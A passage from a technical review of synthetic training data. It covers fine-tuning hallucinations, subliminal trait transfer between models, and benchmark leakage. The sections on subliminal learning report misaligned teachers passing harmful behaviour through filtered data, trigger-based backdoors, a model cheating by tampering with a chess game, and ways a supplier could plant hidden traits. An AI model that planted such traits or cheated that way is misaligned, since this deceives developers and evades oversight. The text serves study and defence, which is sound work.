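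The original experiment used one model, since superseded, but later work has reproduced the effect in others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

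Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gained tighter control by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. After they replaced all the training facts of one type with new ones, accuracy on other questions of that type fell by more than half, with smaller losses elsewhere. How the new facts were distributed mattered more than their overall share. Accuracy fell slowly at first if a type still included some known facts, but it fell sharply with even a small number of new facts if every fact of that type was new. A small batch of specialist answers could therefore do more harm than its size suggests.

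Stopping early may not always help, because fine-tuning can damage old knowledge quickly even when the model learns new facts slowly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in only partly prevented the loss. The result may not carry over to ordinary post-training, because the models were tiny and everyone in the basic fine-tuning set was new.

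### A habit of guessing or interference between facts

Gekhman and colleagues thought the losses supported Schulman's view that the model was learning to answer without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested that explanation against another, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the model lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on real places when the invented names were realistic. It lost at most 4 points with the codes, although it had learned both sets fully.

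They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store that pairs an internal vector k for each place with a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new place j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old place h by

$$\delta_y = \eta \,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \,\langle k_j,\, k_h \rangle$$

Here η is the step size and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two places' vectors are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning that a random code is in Greece barely affects its answer for Milan.

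This explains the forgetting more convincingly than a general habit of guessing does, since such a habit should have appeared with the codes as well. A habit might still have formed but stayed confined to questions containing codes. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on facts the model had known before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman's claim also concerned facts it had never known.

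### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested those cases directly. They argued that a model which can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question can still lower its loss with one "blind guess" that serves for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

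L is the loss and s_i is the training target for question i. Under SFT, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question lay outside its knowledge.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and set the target answer to B or C for every unfamiliar one. The model still favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but its answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a second experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's tendency to abstain no longer depended on how familiar the question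 was.

These experiments are the best support for Schulman's argument, because the training targets alone determined whether the model guessed or abstained. But they used one older model tuned for narrow tasks, and the theory describes wholly unfamiliar questions better than the partly familiar ones that users often ask.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

A model can hallucinate before it has seen any post-training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes how errors arise in pretraining from why they survive post-training, and attributes their survival to tests that penalise uncertainty. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain classes of facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments,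 models began making confident errors about unseen people at the same point in pretraining as they gained knowledge of the people in the data.

In the idealised count, pretraining leaves the 40 gaps and some tendency to fill them with guesses. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken that tendency, and can open new gaps among the other 60. Asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning will identify the new gaps. Showing how far the training answers caused the guessing requires a comparison like Kang and colleagues', between models trained on different targets for the same questions.

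### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to test the student first and drop the examples it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that this removed most of the damage from long training without lowering peak accuracy. But the test required 170 generated answers per question, more than 15 million in total, and its results applied only to that model. Training only on the facts the model knew best, labeled HighlyKnown, gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for MaybeKnown examples, which seem to teach a model to use knowledge it holds less firmly.

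*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models hallucinated least in long answers when they were trained on claims that their own internal representations indicated were true. A student model may therefore learn better from text it generates and filters this way than from verified text from other sources.

Filtering out new facts is not an option if the student must learn them. Kaplan and colleagues instead made a frozen copy of the student after one pass over known facts, then penalised the student for drifting from the copy's probabilities. The student learned nearly as many new facts, and its loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. Forgetting was milder with ordinary instruction data. After standard SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy was 2.6 points below its starting level, though 7.4 below its peak. Dang and colleagues had some success with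 a simpler method, adding a few known facts late in training.

Another approach keeps the unknown questions and changes their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set that was half unknown. Their figures, converted here to outcomes per 100 test questions at the best stopping point, stand beside the idealised case:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
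| Idealised, always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Idealised, abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| PaLM 2-S, always answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2-S, trained to abstain | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Abstention training avoided about 35 wrong answers but lost about 7 right ones, so some of the refusals were needless. That is a worthwhile trade for most uses where errors are harmful. But the model's score on a right-or-wrong benchmark would drop from 43 to 36, and a developer who chose by that score would pick the version without abstention training, which makes far more errors. Rewriting takes more work for long answers, because somebody must remove the unfamiliar claims and keep the rest. A developer also cannot safely reuse a teacher's refusals, because they reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's.

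Reinforcement learning can reward a model more for abstaining than for answering wrongly. Kang and colleagues used the scores from the idealised example (2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed. Goldberg pointed out that if a model never says "I don't know", the algorithm has no such replies to reward, so the model first needs some SFT on them. Goldberg added that a badly set reward can make the model say it too often. Raters' preference for confident answers can also discourage abstaining.

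Reward models also have knowledge gaps. Kang and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5's answers, labelled for accuracy, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained a second on answers from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built from. Where that model lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. In biographies, 47% of the stated facts were true after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Some of the improvement came from answers that gave less detail.

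A newer method takes the reward from a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a false claim. Goodfire, which developed the method, reports that it reduced hallucinations by 58% in one model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The 58% figure applies when the probe also monitors the model's answers during use.

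## Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the student learned things that were present in its training text, such as a layout, a wrong figure, or an answer it had no way of knowing. In subliminal learning, the text never mentions the trait that passes to the student. The standard example is a model that comes to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

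Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They made a teacher model by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes each conversation) telling it to love owls, or in some versions by fine-tuning it. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers and discarded every reply that was not a plain list in the required format. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

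*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, student models fine-tuned on a teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. This comparison was needed because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself have changed what a model says about animals. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

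A liking for owls is harmless, so the researchers also tried a misaligned teacher, made by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. Although they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning traces that reached the right answer and looked aligned, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This version is the closest to normal practice, since developers commonly filter traces this way.

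Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits. They asked language models to classify the data, put many examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read samples themselves. None of these methods reliably found any hidden references. The data also lost its effect on other models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano but not of Qwen2.5, which suggests that the lists contained patterns specific to one model, not faint allusions to owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

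### Why shared weights lead to transfer

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a teacher and student start from identical weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A first-order calculation shows why.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights once it has the trait. If δ is small, the teacher's output scores f for an input x are approximately

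$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\delta$$

where the matrix J(x) gives the effect of each weight on each score. Suppose the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. Its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\delta$$

and the inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

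$$\delta^\top \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order the student never moves against the teacher's change. It is zero only if that change does not affect the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. The change that made the teacher favor owls probably also shifted its probabilities for numbers slightly, and a student that learns to match those probabilities makes part of the same change to its own weights. The argument also holds for the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the variance of the score changes under the model's own probabilities replaces the squared length.

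If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some objective, the student's step also improves the student's performance on that objective, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Cloud and colleagues showed a similar effect in a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits even though it was trained on no digit images and none of the teacher's output scores for the digit classes.

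The calculation makes strong assumptions: the teacher and student share an architecture and exact starting weights, the teacher's change is small, and the student takes a single step of plain gradient descent towards the teacher's complete outputs. A real student takes thousands of steps, usually with a more elaborate optimiser, and learns from sampled tokens that have passed a filter. A teacher with an owl prompt has not changed its weights, so the argument applies to it only to the extent that a small weight change would imitate the prompt. A positive inner product also does not indicate how much of the trait will show in the student's behaviour.

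If the student and teacher start from different weights, δ no longer describes a meaningful change to the student, and most of the difference between the two models' outputs is unrelated to the trait. The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough for some movement towards the teacher, but it does not establish whether transfer can happen without them.

### Transfer between different models

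For some time, the evidence suggested that a trait could not pass through unrelated data to a model from a different family. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters, and training other Qwen models on its answers to unrelated questions improved their counting. A Nemotron model trained on such answers scored 9.5% on counting, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

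Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argued that transfer fails between models because different models represent the same concept differently. They tested this indirectly, by measuring how well the internal change that goes with a trait in one model predicted text from another, and found that the change most reliably helped predict the model's own text. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found that transfer was substantially weaker between models than within one.

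Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the question more systematically with small research models. The Pythia models they used mostly have 160 million parameters, and the OLMo models have about a billion. Both families include versions that differ in known ways, such as the random starting weights or the order of the pretraining data. The Pythia versions that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers retrained two of them. These models had no post-training and can't answer questions, so the researchers measured the probability of the animal's name after openings like "My favorite animal is the".

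Tang and colleagues counted "exceedances" to decide whether any transfer had occurred. For each pairing of base models, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased teacher, using a range of training settings, and recorded the highest probability that any control gave to the animal. A student of a biased teacher is an exceedance if it gives the animal a higher probability than any control did. If the highest control gives "dog" 3%, students at 3.5% and 90% both count. The gains below compare each exceeding student with the control trained in the same way.

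| Teacher and student | Exceedances (% of runs) | Median gain among them (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
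| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance can't plausibly explain these counts. Tang and colleagues found 5,010 exceedances among Pythia models when both the initial weights and the data order differed. When they randomly reassigned which runs counted as controls 20,000 times, the 95th percentile was 586 exceedances. But the usual effect between different models is small, and the medians overstate it because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

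"Initial weights" in the table are the random weights a model has before pretraining. The theorem's condition applies to the weights at the start of fine-tuning, so only the rows for the same model meet it. Two models with the same initial weights end pretraining with different weights if they are trained on different text, which may be why sharing initial weights gave no detectable advantage in OLMo.

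This result can be reconciled with the earlier failures, since a gain of one or two points that shows up in a minority of runs is easy to miss in an experiment with a handful of students. Transfer does not strictly require shared weights, but they make it far stronger and more reliable, at least through sampled numbers.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) and *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) found transfer across model families through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite both as showing that preferences can survive in natural-language text after filtering. Prose can carry meaning that unrelated models share, such as a slightly warmer tone around certain subjects, and a filter for explicit mentions will not remove it. Transfer through prose may therefore work differently from transfer through the number lists.

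Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. In on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also trained students and teachers from different stages of Pythia's pretraining, and found that the abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up developed at different times. A developer who tests a teacher on a copy of its own base model and sees no transfer can't conclude that the teacher won't pass traits to other students.

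### What carries the trait

The proposed explanations partly address different questions. Some concern the data. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, by Zur and colleagues, proposed that certain number tokens and animal tokens are accidentally coupled, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues then showed that transfer persists without coupled tokens in the training data. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the relatively few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens.

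Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of each number is enough to transfer the teacher's bias. They kept the prompts and the length of each list but replaced the numbers with independent random draws, in which each number's probability matched how often the biased teacher began a list with it. These synthetic lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. Number frequencies account for much of the transfer in one family of small models, but in larger, instruction-tuned models the transfer seems to depend on the order of the numbers and their relation to the prompt.

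The account of Blank and colleagues concerns what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal state as it processes text, to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers computed one for each trait as

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

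where h is the activation for prompt x. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost no transfer occurred, even though the owl-style system prompt was still there. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, transfer occurred. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

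This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the success of direct steering correlated with the success of subliminal learning at 0.75. Neither steering nor training on numbers produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had the same Qwen model write news summaries, and found that a preference for whales transferred in nearly every answer while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

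*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) disagrees with part of this. Students of a steered teacher reproduced its steering vector, but students of a prompted teacher did not, though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The measurements are not quite comparable, because Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the difference that the trait's own system prompt made. Still, Hadley and Gultepe tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers and failed, which a simple vector account doesn't explain.

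In their other experiment, Hadley and Gultepe tested why a preference for owls would affect the numbers a model writes. The link might be meaningful, as when a model with a preference for cats writes more nines because cats have nine lives, or it might be an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This is good evidence that the links are accidental, and it explains why a different model generally can't pick up the preference from the numbers.

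The traits that pass through are less random than the data that carries them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that among 30 colour preferences, students often moved towards colours similar to the teacher's favourite. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on number lists, then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator, which drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. An explanation that fits most of these results may be that an arbitrary pattern of numbers can correspond to a meaningful direction inside the model, provided the student shares the weights that connect the two.

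Liu and colleagues explain how such a faint pattern builds up. They compared the probability of each number list under the trait prompt and under neutral prompts:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, p)$$

for a list r written in reply to p. Averaged over a biased teacher's own lists, this gap equals a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. A single list's gap predicted the effect of one training step on the student only weakly, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 steps, groups of lists with larger gaps moved students much more consistently towards the trait, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. A person reading individual lists would therefore have almost nothing to find, even knowing the trait.

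### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt could produce. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether more complicated behaviour can also pass through unrelated data, and began with a skill that no model could already have. They created a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen teacher with 35 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher's predictions then explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. Next, the teacher continued lists of words and answered general questions, and the researchers removed any text that contained digits or words from the task. After a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. The untrained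 model gave an answer in the right format 0.1% of the time.

The letter-counting teacher passed on an existing skill more strongly. Its answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best prompt the researchers found reached only 29.8%.

They also trained a steering vector directly on each task. For the random network, the vector did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs halfway between the training values it explained 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. A single vector therefore can't account for everything these students learned, although Blank and colleagues had studied only traits that come from system prompts and similar simple changes.

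A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a harmless one in which the teacher answered in French if the prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the other prompts. The rate ranged from 15% to 39% across three students. In a last experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. After training on numbers, its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

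A student model's misbehaviour is not always proportional to its teacher's. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered teachers, trained students on harmless data, and tested both on 100 prompts that try to elicit forbidden answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, up to 61% of the teacher's shift in behaviour reached the student. In Llama-2-7B, 25% to 32% did, but only when the steering exceeded a certain strength.

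### Why token probabilities carry more

Most of the stronger results from Dubiński and colleagues required the teacher's token probabilities. On the random-network task, a student trained on sampled text learned the format of the answers, but its answers explained none of the variation. The French backdoor did transfer through sampled numbers, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%.

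The reason is statistical. If p is the student's distribution for the next token, q the teacher's, and e_y a list of zeros with a 1 at the sampled token y, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[e_y - p\right] = q - p$$

On average, sampled text pushes the student's scores in the same direction as the full distribution does, but each sample adds a lot of noise. Suppose an ordinary model gives the number 087 a probability of 1.0% at some point in a list, and the owl-loving teacher gives it 1.2%. The full distribution shows this difference directly, while detecting it from samples at two standard errors takes roughly 10,000 draws. Training combines evidence from many tokens and positions, so it does not need 10,000 copies of each prompt, but having only samples is still a large handicap.

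Probabilities can also leak the trait more directly. In their on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues removed all mention of the target animal from the text, but the student still received the probability the teacher assigned to "bear" at every position. Words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded the names of ten animals from the loss (43 tokens, counting plurals and capitalised forms), transfer fell sharply when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, and almost vanished when the student was Pythia-410M.

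This probably explains why the choice of base model matters less for on-policy distillation. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different base model transmitted the preference more strongly than a teacher made from the student's own base. A probability for the word "bear" has the same meaning in any two models with compatible tokenisers. The unrelated text is then only half of the training data, and the other half, the teacher's probabilities, names the animal. In the French experiment, by contrast, Dubiński and colleagues kept only tokens that occur in number lists, so the backdoor had to pass to the student less directly.

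### Defences

All the experiments above take the obvious precaution of filtering the text for mentions of the trait. The evidence on rewriting the data is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, while Liu and colleagues cite evidence that transfer within one model can survive rewriting. Developers who distil token probabilities could also exclude tokens related to a suspected trait, but this only helps against traits they already suspect.

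The simplest protection against model-specific signals is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student. Developers can do this without knowing what the trait is, and it eliminated the transfer of letter counting in the Nemotron test. But the results for prose and for on-policy distillation show that it doesn't protect against every route. It's also inconvenient, because distillation on token probabilities works best within one developer's family of models, where shared checkpoints are most likely. Different product names don't guarantee different base models, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed, and outsiders often can't find out which checkpoint a commercial model came from.

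A developer who knows which trait to worry about can use more precise tools, such as leaving divergence tokens out of the loss. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples, so that the student is less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. Liu and colleagues measured the student's movement towards a known trait during training and penalised it outside a narrow range. This reduced the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little drop in the student's accuracy on its main task.

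An unknown trait is the harder problem. Egan and colleagues propose a method called STIFLE for finding one in the student's weights. The teacher generates data for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the student's base model on each. If Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary between tasks, the suspected trait lies in the direction

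$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

In effect, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three tasks move the weights by 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for a useful skill, and by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 along the direction for owls. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing by the variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 200 for owls. The owl trait stands out because every task moves the weights along its direction by about the same amount.

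Egan and colleagues tried removing animal preferences from Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks, including number lists, reasoning and news summaries. To test each task, they computed the preference's direction in the weights from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student. The preference disappeared, and performance on the task did not suffer. To identify the trait a direction represents, they applied a correction several times larger than the one that removes the trait, and the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This is slightly odd, because such a correction overshoots and pushes the weights the opposite way, but it can help an investigator identify the trait.

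The method returns a direction even when no trait exists, so people still have to interpret the result. It assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks and isn't needed for any of them. Egan and colleagues tested only simple preferences, in one model, with the same system prompt each time, and they note that conditional traits such as backdoors remain to be studied. Backdoors are the traits a developer would most want to catch. The method also requires several varied datasets from one teacher, which a buyer of finished data may not have.

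Amjith and colleagues describe another method, weight lens, which needs only one trained student. It identified the trait of nearly every student they examined, including traits that did not show in generated images. Both methods look for the trait in the trained weights, which contain more evidence of it than the text does.

Someone who supplies training data or a teacher model could deliberately use the same effect to plant a preference or behaviour that inspecting the content would not reveal. For number lists and similar data, they would normally need to know the student's base model, which is no obstacle when that model is public. Records of where the data came from and tests of the finished student offer some protection here too, because neither depends on spotting anything suspicious in the text.

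### From experiments to production models

Whether the effect matters in the training of large commercial models is still unknown. Most of the open experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when they updated all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Tang and colleagues then observed transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, which disproves the strongest version of the claim, but their model had only 160 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 don't settle the question either, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

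The trait can also depend on the prompt. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which it disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training. In their own reasoning tasks, students expressed the preference strongly only when the test question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Commercial models receive many kinds of prompts, so a trait that depends on one kind may rarely appear, and a standard safety test may miss it for the same reason.

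The training data in these experiments is also unusually uniform, because a single teacher with one strong trait writes all of it. A developer's data typically comes from several models and from people, and the developer then trains the model further with rewards. Dilution could weaken a trait, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that production datasets are also much larger and may contain text related to the trait, which could strengthen it. They did not test either possibility. None of these studies has followed a trait through a developer's full post-training process or traced a released product's behaviour to subliminal learning. To do so, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect teacher's data and one without, and compare them across a wide range of prompts.

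## Test questions and judge preferences leaking through generated data

Developers compare student models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Generated training data can raise those scores without making a student more capable. The data may include benchmark questions that were in the teacher's own training data. It may also train the student to write in a style that a particular LLM judge rates highly, which raises the student's score whenever that judge grades the test.

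### How test questions reach the student

Most benchmarks are public, so a teacher model has often been trained on them during pretraining. If a developer prompts it for thousands of varied programming exercises, some may be reworded benchmark problems. Researchers also expose benchmarks to commercial models by using those models in their work. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) cites a review in which about 42% of papers had inadvertently exposed benchmark data to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though exposure doesn't prove that OpenAI then trained on it.

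CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 coding tasks that an OpenAI model wrote. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has the same task with a different function name. That exercise is common enough to come from any textbook, so the overlap doesn't prove that the teacher model reproduced it from HumanEval, but the student model is still trained on a test question. The paper also found matches for 31 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of human-written, openly licensed programs.

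A simple formula gives the effect on a score. If a is the student's true accuracy, c the share of test questions that leaked and m its accuracy on those, the measured score is

$$S = (1-c)\,a + c\,m = a + c\,(m - a)$$

Suppose a student model's true accuracy is 60%, 15% of the questions have leaked, and the student gets 95% of the leaked ones right. Its score is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 95 = 65.25%, a false gain of 5.25 points. A student with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only 0.75 points from the same leak. Leakage therefore inflates the scores of weak models most and makes them look closer to strong ones than they are.

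The value of m depends on how hard the student trains on the leaked questions. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on paraphrases of whole test sets. After 16 passes, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Similar training raised its score on GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, from 28.7% to 95.3%.

Lighter exposure has a smaller effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters that trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3%, 10.8 points above the 42.5% of a student trained on 15,000 clean examples alone. If the gain is proportional to the share of questions leaked, leaking 15% of them would add about 1.6 points. The effect varied widely between tests. The score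 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on AMC 2023 did not change.

### Matching words and matching meaning

Decontamination means finding benchmark questions in the training data and removing them. The simplest check compares whole questions, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A looser check requires only shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens.

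Suppose a public test asks: "At roughly what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest, where air pressure is one third of that at sea level?" A training prompt that adds "Please answer briefly" is not an exact match, but it still contains every eight-word run in the question. A teacher might instead write: "A climber heats melted snow at the top of Everest, in air with only one third of its sea-level pressure. How hot is the water when it boils?" This is the same question, but the longest run the two versions share is "one third of". A German translation might share only "Mount Everest". A check for eight-word runs will miss both the paraphrase and the translation, and a student trained on either will have trained on the test question.

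*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open post-training methods from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an n-gram audit in detail. The developers compared only the prompts, because language models often rewrite the answers in a dataset. They counted a test token as matched if it belonged to an 8-gram that also occurred in the training prompt, and they flagged a test question if a single training prompt matched more than half of its tokens. This caught some near copies, such as mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers.

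The rule can still miss such copies when the text is short. The Everest question has 24 tokens if each word counts as one. A training prompt that changes only "Everest" to "Kilimanjaro" still matches 23 of them. If it also changes "third" to "half", only the first 12 words belong to shared runs of eight words, and the prompt passes because 12 is exactly half of 24.

The Tülu developers treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, and 5.4% of a set of conversations between users and GPT-4 that overlapped with safety tests. Repeated rounds of decontamination lowered the model's scores slightly, possibly because they removed either leaked questions or useful training data. By the formula above, a 2% leak would add at most 0.7 points to the score of the student with 60% accuracy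 and 95% on leaked items. But ten datasets that each leak a different 2% could expose a fifth of the test.

Embedding search compares meaning instead of wording. A small model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The developer sets a threshold and inspects or removes the pairs above it. The Tülu developers tried this and returned to n-grams because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from another question of the same type. For instance, the questions about Kilimanjaro and Everest would probably get a high similarity score.

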